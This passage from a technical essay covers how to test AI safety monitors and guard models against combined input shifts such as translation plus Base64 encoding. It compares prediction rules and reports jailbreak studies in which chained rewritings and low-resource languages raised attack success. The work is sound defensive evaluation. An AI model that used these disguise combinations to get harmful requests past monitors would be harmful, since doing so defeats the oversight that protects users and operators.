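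But a different mechanism can produce the same single-shift rates. Suppose each shift makes a random 6.1% of requests unreadable to the monitor and doesn't change the other scores. The miss rate is again 0.6% at baseline and 6.7% under one shift, but under both shifts it is only 12.4%, as the multiplying rule predicts. So a monitor with a 6.7% miss rate on each of two shifts might miss 12% or 31% of the requests that combine them, and we can't tell which from the single-shift rates.

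Raw scores can show how a shift causes misses. If a shift reduces the margin on every request, the whole distribution moves towards the threshold. If it hides a few requests completely, most scores stay the same and a small cluster appears at the bottom. A tester with access to raw scores should therefore plot them for each single shift before choosing a rule. The spread matters as well as the mean. In this model, doubling the standard deviation with the mean unchanged raises the miss rate from 0.6% to 10.6%.

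Plotting the benign scores is also useful. If they fall by the same amount as the harmful ones, the monitor still ranks requests as well as before and only the threshold is wrong. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of scores computed from language models' internal states, found a similar pattern when shifts preserved the meaning of prompts. F1 at the fixed threshold, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, fell more than AUROC, which measures ranking. In such cases, lowering the threshold would recover the missed requests, but the developer would need to know which inputs carry the shifts. In the model above, if the benign scores have the same spread as the harmful ones and the false-alarm rate starts at 1%, lowering the threshold by two standard deviations for all traffic would raise false alarms on ordinary requests to 37%.

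### When a combination does less damage than predicted

Several mechanisms work against compounding. These cases, again with invented numbers, all start from a baseline miss rate of 5%:

| Mechanism | Shift A alone | Shift B alone | Both | Multiplying predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shift dominates | 15% | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| Both disturb the same feature | 20% | 25% | 25% | 37% |
| One undoes the other | 15% | 30% | 15% | 37% |
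| The combination looks odd | 15% | 20% | 2% | 28% |

When two shifts are combined, one can dominate, so that the other causes little or no further harm. If a monitor can't decode Base64 and catches 40% of encoded requests from their appearance alone, translating the requests into Swahili before encoding them adds no misses. Jeon and colleagues saw the same pattern in image classifiers. Their hardest shift was spurious correlation, in which a feature such as background colour predicts the correct label in training but not in testing. Adding either of their other two shifts to it caused almost no further drop in accuracy.

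**Both shifts disturb the same feature.** A monitor may depend on recognising a few harmful words. Typos and replacing letters with symbols both make those words unrecognisable, so once one has done so, the other has no further effect. In the table, symbols alone would make the monitor miss every request that it misses because of typos. The misses overlap this way only if recognition is all or nothing. If typos and symbols each make a word somewhat harder to recognise, their effects on the monitor's score add up, and the misses can compound as in the threshold model.

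**One shift can undo another.** If someone adds typos to a request and then has a language model translate it, the translator may correct the typos, leaving only the translation shift. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) had a similar problem when it applied up to ten successive edits to each problem description given to language models. Some edits reversed earlier ones and recreated a description already in use, so the sequence had to stop early. A low miss rate on test items like these doesn't measure how well the monitor handles the combined shifts, because the items no longer contain both.

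One shift can also undo another's effect inside the monitor while both shifts are present. For example, harmless padding lowers the score of a probe that averages over all tokens, but the average rises again if the other shift spreads the harmful content through the whole text.

Combining two disguises can make text so strange that the monitor flags nearly all of it, harmful or benign. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* shows how disguising only the harmful items can hide this problem. With only the harmful prompts encoded, the scores separated them from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. When both classes were encoded, the mean AUROC on Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Phi models was 0.50 to 0.51, which is no better than chance.

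The effects of the same two shifts can also compound on some requests and cancel out on others. That would produce the pattern Sawada and Kasahara found, in which many outcomes changed but the total barely did.

### Whether an interaction exists depends on the scale

An interaction is the difference between the result in a combined cell and its reference prediction, and compounding means that the result is worse than predicted. Both depend on the rule used to make the prediction. Suppose the invented monitor misses 35% of Swahili requests in Base64. Its misses compound under the worst-single rule (which predicts 20%), the adding rule (30%) and the multiplying rule (28.4%). Under the log-odds rule, which predicts 45.6%, the monitor misses fewer requests than expected.

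Real data can behave in the same way. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested the robot policy OpenVLA-OFT under six perturbations and all 15 pairs of them, with 2,000 trials per condition. They concluded that perturbations interact, because success under pairs was consistently lower than independence implied. Their measure has the same sign as the multiplying rule's error. Here are three of the pairs, using the 97.1% success rate from their main results as the baseline:

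| Pair of perturbations | Observed success | Multiplying | Adding | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and sensor noise | 51.1% | 63.1% | 60.2% | 31.1% |
| Lighting and object layout | 57.2% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 25.8% |
| Camera and robot starting position | 19.1% | 23.1% | −0.7% | 2.5% |

In all 15 pairs, the policy did worse than the multiplying rule predicts, by 3.4 to 12.9 points. It did worse than the adding rule predicts in seven pairs and better in eight. It did better than both the log-odds rule and the threshold model with normal scores predict in all 15. So whether these perturbations compound depends on the scale. Fei and colleagues' broader conclusion, that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable", is stronger than their results support, since they compared those results with only one rule.

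Psychologists have long known about this problem. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) discusses memory experiments, in which researchers use the probability of a correct answer to infer something hidden, such as the quality of a memory. If the curve linking the two isn't a straight line, equal changes in one correspond to unequal changes in the other. One of the paper's examples is the normal curve from signal detection theory, which links d′, a measure of how well someone distinguishes signal from noise, to the probability of a correct response. The curve in the threshold model above has the same shape.

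Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the starting speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h. Whether the starting speed "interacts" with the increase depends on whether one measures speed or time.

An interaction is removable if it vanishes under some rescaling that keeps the measurements in the same order. In a two-by-two grid, this covers every case where both shifts raise the miss rate and the combination raises it further. If the miss rate is 5% with neither shift, 15% with one and 20% with the other, any combined rate above 20% counts as "no interaction" on some scale. Only a crossover can't be removed. Suppose switching from English to Swahili raises the miss rate from 5% to 15% in plain text but lowers it from 40% to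 25% in Base64. The interaction remains under every such rescaling, because none can reverse the direction of either change.

Grids with at least three levels of each factor allow another check, called double cancellation, which Loftus takes from measurement theory. Call three languages r, q and p, and three encodings a, b and c. Suppose recall is higher in cell rb than in qc, and higher in qa than in pb. If the effects of language and encoding add on some scale, then r + b > q + c and q + a > p + b. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q leaves r + a > p + c, so recall must also be higher in ra than in pc. If it isn't, no rescaling removes the interaction, even without a crossover. Sampling error can produce apparent violations, so a tester should look for large ones.

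Loftus argued that in memory research, the probability of a correct answer isn't interesting in itself. A safety monitor's operator does care about the miss rate itself, because every miss is a harmful request that went through. A 31% miss rate is equally bad whether or not a change of scale makes the interaction disappear, but the choice of scale matters for explaining the result and for predicting miss rates under untested combinations of shifts.

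The problem is extreme when a metric is already near its floor or ceiling. Kramár and colleagues' mean linear probe missed 99.13% of long attacks, so a second shift could raise its miss rate by at most 0.87 percentage points. The miss rate can't show compounding in this case, however much further the probe's scores fall.

A monitor can miss almost nothing under each shift alone and still miss many harmful requests under both. Suppose its mean score on harmful requests is 5 standard deviations above the threshold and each of two shifts lowers it by 2. Under one shift it misses 0.13% of harmful requests, so a test of 200 will probably find no misses. Under both it misses 15.9%. Judged by miss rates alone, the shifts seem to interact, but their effects on the score simply add. Near a 100% miss rate, the error is reversed. If each shift alone gives a 90% miss rate and the two together give 98%,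 the shifts seem to cancel under the adding rule, but only because the miss rate cannot exceed 100%.

### The same disagreement in pharmacology

Pharmacologists need a reference prediction to decide whether two drugs reinforce each other, but they still widely debate what non-interaction means, according to *A foundation for reference models for drug combinations*. The two main definitions are Bliss independence and Loewe additivity.

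Under Bliss independence, two drugs with fractional effects y₁ and y₂ have an expected joint effect of y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂ (*What is synergy?*). This is equivalent to multiplying the fractions that remain after each drug. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* gives the example of two drugs that each reduce tumour growth to 40% of normal, which together should reduce it to 16%. For a monitor that catches everything at baseline, Bliss independence is the same as multiplying the recall it retains under each shift.

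Loewe additivity instead treats the two drugs as if they were doses of one drug. Let D₁ be the dose of drug 1 that would produce the observed effect alone, and D₂ the corresponding dose of drug 2. A combination of smaller doses d₁ and d₂ shows no interaction if

d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ = 1.

*A Combination of Psidium guajava and Seriphium plumosum Modulates Glucose Metabolism*, a study of two plant extracts, introduces the formula with the premise that a drug can't reinforce itself.

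The threshold model shows why the premise matters. Suppose garbling 10% of the letters in a request lowers its score by one standard deviation, and garbling 20% lowers it by two. If the 20% is treated as two separate shifts of 10%, multiplying predicts a 12.4% miss rate. The actual rate is 30.9%, so garbling appears to compound with itself. Loewe's formula gives 10/20 + 10/20 = 1, which means there is no interaction.

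*The many dimensions of combination therapy* argues that the two models are not really rivals. In the original literature, Bliss independence applies to drugs that act on different targets and Loewe additivity to drugs that act on the same one. By analogy, one might use Loewe for typos combined with symbol substitutions and Bliss for typos combined with long context. The analogy is imperfect because a monitor usually reduces everything to one score, so two shifts that disturb different features may act like two doses of the same drug if both lower that score.

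Loewe additivity also needs a dose–response curve for each drug, which Bliss independence doesn't need. Some shifts have a natural dose, such as the share of garbled letters or the length of the padding, and a tester can measure the miss rate at several doses. Other shifts lack a natural dose. Encoding 40% of a request in Base64 isn't useful for this purpose, and no amount of Swahili is obviously equivalent to a given number of typos.

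### Stating the overestimate

A convenient way to report the interaction is as an overestimate:

overestimate = predicted recall − observed recall.

A positive value means the single-shift results made the monitor look better than it was. In the threshold model, multiplying overestimates recall by 18.5 points under two shifts and 51.4 under three. If the invented monitor misses 35% of Swahili requests in Base64, the worst-single rule overestimates recall by 15 points, adding by 5 and multiplying by 6.6, while log-odds underestimates it by 10.6.

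Single-shift scores can be combined into a prediction in several ways, and a tester who picks the rule after seeing the results can usually find one that shows compounding and another that doesn't. The tester should therefore name the rule before running the combined cells. A reasonable default is to multiply the baseline recall by the fraction of it retained under each shift. This needs only the published rates, and it gives a recall between 0 and 1 whenever neither shift improves recall. The report should also include the worst single-shift result, to show whether the combination is worse than any shift tested alone, and the miss rate in every cell, so that readers can apply a different rule. The gap between predicted and measured recall depends on several measured rates, so it is usually less precise than the combined miss rate.

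Geneticists compare organisms that carry two mutations with a prediction from each mutation alone, and once they have measured enough combinations, they can use the results to choose the prediction rule. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* recommends a rule under which most pairs count as non-interacting, so that an interaction indicates something unusual about that pair. *Genetic landscape of T cells identifies synthetic lethality for T-ALL* uses multiplication because earlier work had found its predictions the most accurate, and reports that three other formulas made no material difference. In Fei and colleagues' data, the choice made a large difference, and multiplying erred in the same direction for every pair. A tester who sees such a pattern should suspect the rule before concluding that 15 pairs each have a special interaction.

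### Predicting three shifts from pairs

Measured pairs make much better predictions of three-way combinations than single shifts do. If the interactions between pairs are known and there is no further three-way interaction on the multiplicative scale, then

r_ABC = (r_AB × r_AC × r_BC × r₀) ÷ (r_A × r_B × r_C).

In the threshold model, the formula predicts a recall of 40.4% under three shifts. The actual figure is 30.9%, so the overestimate shrinks from 51.4 points to 9.6. The formula still overestimates recall because it accounts for the interactions between pairs of shifts but not for the further loss as the mean score falls below the threshold.

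Arif and colleagues have a more flexible method. They run all tests with one or two perturbations, then train a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict the results with three or four. With three perturbations at five non-zero severities each, they would run 15 single tests and 75 pairs to predict 125 triples. On four image tasks and one language task, the error was below 7% and the method cut model runs by 60–80%. That error is for robustness averaged over many combinations, where mistakes in opposite directions can cancel. The prediction for any one combination could be much further off, including the worst one, which is usually what a safety tester is looking for.

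## What image and multimodal experiments say about combining shifts

No rule reliably predicts the error rate in a combined cell, so researchers have to measure it. This is easier with images than with harmful requests, because a short program can blur, rotate and recolour a photograph in any combination without changing the correct label. Image researchers have therefore filled in large grids, and their results give some idea of which shifts are worth combining.

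### Training on one corruption at a time

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on clean images and on six corruptions: a contrast change, blur, random noise, inverted colours, a 90° rotation and a swirl. Each training image had at most one corruption, while the test images had two to six, in 160 combinations. The team repeated the experiment on handwritten characters, small photographs of objects, and faces.

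A developer does something similar after finding a monitor's weak spots with single-shift tests and adding examples of each to the training data. The monitor's single-shift scores then look excellent. On single corruptions, Mason and colleagues' classifiers came close to the accuracy of a model trained and tested on clean images, which serves as the ceiling. They were still far above chance with two corruptions and did fairly well with three, but they rarely did better than chance with five or six.

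Part of this decline occurs because blur and noise destroy information in the images. But inverting the colours and rotating by 90° can both be undone exactly, so they lose no information. Classifiers with ordinary training fell short of the ceiling on every pair of corruptions, including pairs that lose no information.

The team also tried contrastive training, which pushes a network to represent an image the same way whatever its corruption. This helped only slightly. To find out why, they scored how similarly each neuron near the output responded to an image's singly corrupted versions. On handwritten characters, this score had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations. That accuracy correlated instead with how closely a neuron's response to the combination matched its response to one of the single corruptions, which can't be measured without running the combination. Similarity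 between a probe's inputs in English and Swahili, and in plain text and Base64, is therefore weak evidence about Swahili in Base64.

A modular network that uses a separate component to undo each corruption did better in almost every comparison, but using it requires knowing which corruptions are present.

The order in which shifts are applied also matters. Blurring a noisy image smears the noise, while adding noise to a blurred image leaves sharp specks. Mason and colleagues tested all 30 ordered pairs of shifts and sampled the orders for larger combinations. Similarly, translating a request and then encoding it gives a different text from encoding it first, and a translator may be unable to translate the encoded version. A tester should record the order as part of the cell's definition.

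### When one shift dominates

Jeon and colleagues compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, training more than 100,000 models. They created shifts by changing what the training data contained. In one dataset the label is a shape, and colour can go wrong in three ways:

- **Spurious correlation:** almost every square is red and almost every heart is blue, with 1% of examples breaking the pattern.
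- **Low data drift:** the training set contains very few red shapes.
- **Unseen data shift:** it contains no blue shapes at all.

The test set has every colour and shape in equal numbers. The team combined shifts by applying a different one to each attribute, such as a spurious correlation for the object's colour and an unseen value for the background.

Accuracy usually fell as the number of shifts rose, but a spurious correlation alone was harder than low data drift and unseen data combined, so a cell with one shift can be worse than one with two. This comparison needs training sets of equal size, so it was mainly limited to two of the datasets. Jeon and colleagues chart the results for each type of shift, while their tables average over all of them. In those averages, a standard network trained from scratch reached 62.4% accuracy, and simple image augmentations raised that to 69.8%.

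Methods that improved accuracy under one shift also tended to help under the others, even when they were designed for only one. Monitors may be less consistent, since the ranking of the Gemini monitors changed from one shift to another.

A monitor's training data can also contain spurious correlations. If every encoded example is harmful, the monitor can learn to flag encoding. The smaller Granite Guardian model flagged all harmless Morse code, as it might if it had learned such a correlation, though its training data may not be the cause. For such a monitor, encoding also dominates the false alarms, because translating a harmless request before encoding it can't raise a false alarm rate that is already 100%.

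### Damaging text, pictures and sound together

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, tested models that take text, pictures and sound together. They asked 273 multiple-choice questions and damaged one or more of the three inputs by dropping words, adding visual noise or muting the sound, for example. They ran 14 models on single kinds of damage and four of them on 29 combinations. These are the accuracies of the four:

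| Model | No damage | Weakest single result | Weakest combination | Combinations below the weakest single result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.15% | 72.57% | 73.92% | 0 of 29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.95% | 67.40% | 70.14% | 0 of 29 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.63% | 64.10% | 63.01% | 3 of 29 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.50% | 61.38% | 63.42% | 0 of 29 |

Qwen's three exceptions are at most 1.09 points below its weakest single result. At face value, combining damage seems to matter little once the worst single result is known.

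However, the comparison favours the combinations, because each model's weakest single result comes from text damaged at severity 70, the highest level, while many of the combinations damage the text only at severity 30. A fairer test compares each combination with its own components at the same severities, which the published results allow for two models. On this test, Gemini 3 Flash scores lower on the combination than on its weakest component in one of 29 cases, by 0.4 points. Qwen does so in nine cases, by up to 7.4 points.

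The four combinations of dropped words and visual noise show how much the severities matter for Qwen:

| Severity (words / noise) | Dropped words alone | Noise alone | Adding the drops predicts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 | 72.2% | 72.3% | 70.9% | 68.0% |
| 30 / 70 | 72.2% | 70.4% | 69.0% | 63.0% |
| 70 / 30 | 64.1% | 72.3% | 62.8% | 70.4% |
| 70 / 70 | 64.1% | 70.4% | 60.8% | 65.9% |

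Qwen's accuracy is below the adding rule's prediction on two of these four cells, by 2.9 and 5.9 points, and above it on the other two, by 7.6 and 5.0 points. These differences largely cancel, so the average that Kang and colleagues report is only 0.94 points above the prediction, which looks like no interaction. A tester who averages interactions over a grid can miss compounding in this way.

The third row also calls for caution because adding mild noise to badly damaged text appears to raise accuracy by six points, which is hard to explain. With 273 questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so some of these gaps could be chance. A more consistent pattern is that with heavy visual noise, all 14 models did worse with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may rely more on text that looks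 mostly intact. A monitor might similarly flag a heavy disguise more readily than a light one, so a grid containing only the most extreme level of each factor could miss the combination where the monitor does worst.

Some of the combined scores are also too high because human checkers removed damaged pictures and sounds that they could no longer interpret. At severity 70 they removed 83% of the partly covered pictures and 56% of the muted recordings, and the remaining questions were probably easier. Gemini 3 Flash scored 82.26% with many words missing and half-muted sound, which is higher than its score with no damage. The same bias can affect a monitor test if quality checks remove more items from the combined cells than from the others. Comparing the cells on only the items that survived in all of them avoids this bias.

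Kang and colleagues also measured how much the damage affected people. On questions whose original answer was still defensible, the worst combination of text and picture damage lowered model accuracy by 12.0 points and human accuracy by 3.2 points. That gap of 8.8 points is almost the same as the 8.9-point gap for damaged text alone. The gap was 10.9 points when all three inputs were damaged. Small differences between these gaps mean little because each condition used a different set of questions, but the comparison suggests that much of the extra harm from combining types of damage came from the questions becoming harder for people as well as models.

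Newer benchmarks combine shifts by design. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025) corrupts video and sound at the same time, using 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. Measuring how the two corruptions interact would also require the same clips with only the sound or only the picture corrupted.

### When the attacker fits one change to the other

All the shifts so far are fixed in advance. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, instead let an attacker search for the most damaging changes. The attacker could rotate and shift a photograph slightly, alter its pixels by amounts too small to see, or do both. One of their classifiers had trained on both kinds of attack, but never on the two together:

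| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.42% |
| Rotation and shift | 76.14% |
| Pixel changes | 51.48% |
| Whichever of the two works better on each image | 49.79% |
| Both on the same image | 10.47% |

Multiplying the retained accuracy predicts 45.4% accuracy under both attacks together, and the log-odds rule predicts 34.7%. Actual accuracy was far lower, with the classifier failing on nearly 90% of images when the attacker combined the two attacks. An attacker who could try both but use only one gained little over using pixel changes alone.

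The attack's design partly explains the size of the drop. The attack tries 300 rotations and shifts of the image, keeps the most damaging one, and then computes new pixel changes for the resulting image. The combined attack therefore uses different pixel changes from the single attack, so the drop reflects both the combination itself and the fitting of one change to the other. The attacker also had full access to the classifier, whereas someone attacking a deployed monitor may see only whether it blocked a request. The result is best read as a warning about how bad the worst combination can be.

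It also shows that training on each shift separately doesn't necessarily protect against the two together. When Rowe and colleagues trained a classifier on single and combined attacks in turn, its accuracy under the same combined attack was 37.60%.

*TESTNAV* (2026) automates the search for damaging combinations of shifts within a fixed budget, for image, language and code models. It points out that well-known test suites in all three fields, including the image benchmark ImageNet-C, apply each kind of change separately. Such a search is good at finding failures, but because it selects bad cases, its failure rate doesn't estimate the miss rate on a random sample of combined inputs.

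### Avoiding two tests of the same weakness

A tester can test only a few factors, and two of them may measure nearly the same thing. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) propose a way to detect this. Two corruptions overlap if training on one also makes a model robust to the other.

The method uses three copies of the same model: one trained on clean data, one with corruption 1 added, and one with corruption 2 added. Robustness is accuracy under a corruption divided by accuracy on clean data. The score then takes three steps:

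1. On corruption 2, divide the robustness gained by training on corruption 1 by the robustness gained by training on corruption 2 itself.
2. Do the same on corruption 1, with the roles reversed.
3. Average the two ratios, and replace a negative average with zero.

In an invented example, a monitor keeps 70% of its recall when a request has typos and 60% when symbols replace some letters. Training on typos raises these figures to 90% and 84%, while training on symbols raises them to 82% and 90%. Typo training therefore gives 24 of the 30 points that symbol training gives on symbols, a ratio of 0.8, and symbol training gives 12 of the 20 points that typo training gives on typos, a ratio of 0.6. The overlapping score is the average of the two ratios, 0.7, so a test that includes both shifts as separate factors largely measures the same thing twice.

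Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap score for every pair of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. The different kinds of noise overlapped strongly, and blurs, noise and other corruptions that damage fine texture also overlapped with one another. The benchmark's average therefore gives extra weight to robustness against these overlapping corruptions. One training method, DeepAugment, improved an error score by 22 points on the eight most overlapping corruptions and by 10 on the other seven. Another method, ANT, improved it by 21 points on the first group and 5 on the second.

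The team also found that two corruptions, a plain border around the image and a plain square covering part of it, overlapped with none of the 15. Three of the four models known for doing well on ImageNet-C did worse than a standard model on both. Laugros and colleagues therefore suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already there.

A safety tester who adapts this method should include harmless items with the same shift in the extra training data, and compare the monitors at the same false-alarm rate. A monitor trained only on harmful typos could learn to flag all misspelt text, which would also raise recall on symbols and make the overlap look larger than it is. The method can also take a lot of computation. Laugros and colleagues had to train 30 models, which took two weeks on one graphics processor. Retraining a probe usually takes little computation,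 but a tester may have no way to retrain a company's guard model. The tester could instead check whether two shifts make the monitor miss the same requests, though this is a rougher substitute.

A low overlapping score also doesn't mean that two shifts are harmless together, because it measures only the weaknesses they share when applied separately. As in the threshold model, shifts that disturb different features can still lower the same monitor score and compound.

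### Where the analogy with text breaks down

Image corruptions often destroy information, so even a perfect classifier would lose accuracy. In a sample that Kang and colleagues checked, people answered 96.7% of undamaged questions correctly but only 76.2% under the worst damage to all three inputs. By contrast, Base64 encoding loses no information, and a good translation keeps nearly all of the meaning. If someone translates a harmful request, encodes it and buries it in a long document, a program or a capable model may still recover it. We therefore can't use the collapse at five or six image corruptions to estimate how quickly a text monitor fails. The pairs of shifts that lose no information are closer to the text case, and they also reduce accuracy somewhat.

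A disguised request is a practical threat only if the target model can decode it. A combination of shifts that was harmless because the model couldn't decode the request may become dangerous with a more capable model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

Image classifiers, unlike monitors, also have to name the right object or person, so detecting that a picture looks odd doesn't make them more accurate. A monitor that flags everything odd will flag harmless requests that look odd, and accuracy on corrupted images has no equivalent of that error. The image experiments therefore can't predict how combined shifts affect harmless requests.

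Both Mason and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues mostly average over combinations of shifts that they chose themselves. Even if the average is reassuring, or one shift clearly tends to dominate, a few combinations could still defeat the monitor almost every time, and an attacker needs only one of them.

### What this means for choosing factors

Counting shifts is a poor way to decide which cells to test. A tester can start by grouping candidate shifts that exploit the same weakness. For example, typos, symbol substitution and odd spacing might become levels of a single spelling factor, with language, encoding and length as separate factors. If an attacker could easily combine two changes from the same group, one level should include both.

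Combinations that include the hardest single shift shouldn't take up most of the testing, because the monitor's miss rate on that shift may already be too high to rise much. One or two of them are enough to check whether that shift dominates. More of the testing should go to pairs of shifts that the monitor handles well separately, particularly if its developer trained it on each one alone. These pairs have the most reassuring single-shift scores, and the miss rate has the most room to rise when the shifts are combined.

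Each factor that varies in degree should have both a mild and a severe level. Shifts that leave the request usable by the target model are also preferable.

The main grid should use fixed combinations, because they let testers attribute a failure to particular shifts. In a few separate cells, an attacker can tune the second change after applying the first. The results from these cells should stay separate from the grid's averages, because they estimate what a determined attacker could achieve, not how often the monitor fails on a typical combined input.

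## Combining rewriting, encoding and language

Researchers have also combined shifts in text by rewriting the same request twice, translating jailbreaks, and writing one language in another's alphabet. Most of these experiments measure attack success, and only a few run a monitor on the same prompts.

### Chaining two rewriting methods

Bugnot and colleagues wrote twelve "mutators", each of which has a language model rewrite a request in one way. One translates the request, and others replace letters with symbols, apply a cipher, set the request in a story, or add false claims about what is acceptable. The mutators form 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, in which the output of the first is fed into the second. The team applied every pair to 520 harmful requests and tested the results on DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

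An attack counted as successful if automatic judges found the answer both unsafe and responsive to the original request. Most mutators rarely succeeded alone, with an average success rate of 14.8% on GPT-3.5 and 7.0% on GPT-4. The story mutator was the exception, at 69.9% and 46.6%.

A pair of mutators had to meet two criteria, completeness and validity. Completeness requires both rewritings to be recognisable in the final prompt, which the team checked with a separate classifier for each mutator. Validity applies the worst-single rule to attack success, so the pair must have a higher success rate than either mutator alone. The team calculated validity only on complete prompts, and dropped every pair with fewer complete prompts than the median pair.

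Only 5 to 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18 pairs) met both criteria, depending on the target model. The order of the mutators mattered a great deal. When symbol substitution came first, most pairs produced no prompt in which both changes survived. When the story mutator came second, the pair often did better than the weaker mutator alone, but not better than the story mutator alone. Pairs generally did worse when the story mutator came first. No pair did better than both of its mutators on all three models.

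These percentages count the pairs that the team dropped, about half of the total, as failures, even though those pairs had too few complete prompts to judge. Among the remaining pairs, about 10 to 28% met both criteria. A pair passes if it beats the better of its two mutators by any margin. The pair's rate covers only the requests where both rewritings survived, while the single-mutator rates cover all 520, so the two rates may come from requests of different difficulty.

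No pair worked on all three models, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 14% of the 132 pairs worked on each model, independently of the other models, we would expect about 0.4 pairs (132 × 0.14³) to work on all three. The result rules out strong agreement between the models, but chance alone would usually leave no pair that worked on all of them.

Bugnot and colleagues chose three old target models, partly because newer safeguards might block every weak method and leave nothing to compare. Their simulated attacker also applies two mutators in a fixed order and does not adapt after a refusal. A real attacker can try other orders, add a third mutator and keep what works, so the study gives a lower limit on how effective combinations can be.

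### A jailbreak with answers in four languages

In *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, Addagada (2026) tested whether a jailbreak and a second language reinforce each other. The jailbreak is structural, which means that it disguises a harmful request as a pattern for the model to complete. Addagada used 30 general harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench and 30 requests about financial crime from a set called FinProof. The prompt stayed in English, apart from an instruction to answer in English, Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. These are the attack success rates:

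| Model and requests | Plain request, English | Jailbreak, English answer | Jailbreak, Spanish answer | Jailbreak, Hindi answer | Jailbreak, Arabic answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, general | 3.4% | 80.0% | 72.4% | 46.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, general | 0.0% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, financial | 6.7% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 69.0% | 100.0% |
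| Gemini 2.5 Flash, financial | 0.0% | 100.0% | 62.1% | 60.0% | 33.3% |

Eleven of the twelve non-English cells have lower values than the English cell in the same row. Addagada's explanation is that the jailbreak has already overcome the model's refusal, so changing the language can't reduce refusals much further. But models write vaguer and less complete answers in languages for which they have less training data, and the judge counted an answer only if it was specific enough to act on.

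That explanation fits some cells better than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash often ignored the language instruction on the financial requests, answering in English 78 to 89% of the time in the Spanish and Arabic conditions. Poor Arabic therefore can't be the main reason for the fall from 100% to 33%. Addagada suggests that the instruction made the model more likely to refuse. Whatever the cause, most of the answers in that cell lack the language shift it is supposed to test.

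The pattern doesn't seem to come from the choice of judge. A DeepSeek model regraded a smaller repeat of the experiment and agreed with the original Gemini judge on 93.1% of 377 verdicts, and its verdicts showed the same decline.

However, this was a pilot with two models from one company. Each cell had about 30 items, so the 80.0% in the first row has a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 91%. The English jailbreak succeeded on 97% to 100% of the financial requests, so the success rate had almost no room to rise in six of the twelve comparisons. Addagada's sign test (p ≈ 0.003) treats the twelve comparisons as independent, although the three in each row share one English cell.

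The grid also has no cells for plain requests with non-English answers. The combination did worse than the jailbreak alone, but without the effect of language alone, we can't calculate what the multiplying or log-odds rule would have predicted.

### When a second language helps the attacker

Combinations looked more dangerous in earlier work. In 2023, Wei and colleagues traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. A model's other goals, such as following instructions, can compete with safety, and the model may be able to process unusual inputs that its safety training never covered. They also combined several techniques in one prompt, and later test sets have reused one of these combinations.

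Deng and colleagues paired harmful requests in several languages with an English jailbreak instruction. *SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates of 81% on ChatGPT and 41% on GPT-4.

Translation alone has since become a weaker attack. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) concludes that translating a harmful request into a language with little training data no longer works well. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found that English was the least safe language for many models. But a safeguard that handles plain requests in many languages may still fail on translated jailbreaks. In the tests reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), protection against jailbreaks was the weakest kind of safeguard, especially outside English.

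Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter filled the cells that are missing from Addagada's grid. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil and colleagues (2025) crossed two jailbreaks with ten languages on six models, and also ran the plain requests in every language. One jailbreak restates the request in formal logic. The other is a fixed adversarial prompt with rules against refusing and a machine-optimised suffix. The table shows five of the 108 combined cells on HarmBench, which has 200 requests. The last column applies the multiplying rule to the share of requests that didn't produce an unsafe answer:

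| Model, jailbreak and language | Neither shift | Language alone | Jailbreak alone | Both | Multiplying predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, adversarial prompt, Bengali | 4.0% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 82.0% | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, adversarial prompt, Chinese | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% | below 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, adversarial prompt, Turkish | 13.5% | 28.0% | 47.5% | 92.0% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adversarial prompt, Telugu | 6.0% | 50.0% | 94.5% | 60.0% | 97.1% |
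| Qwen2.5 7B, logic, Swahili | 11.5% | 17.0% | 80.0% | 12.0% | 81.2% |

In the first three rows, the shifts compound on any reasonable scale. For GPT-4o in Bengali, even the log-odds rule predicts only 27%. The Sonnet row is the most worrying because a tester would not have expected 45% from the single-shift results. The adversarial prompt never worked in English, and plain Chinese requests were slightly safer than plain English ones. In the last two rows, a jailbreak that works well in English no longer works well in the second language.

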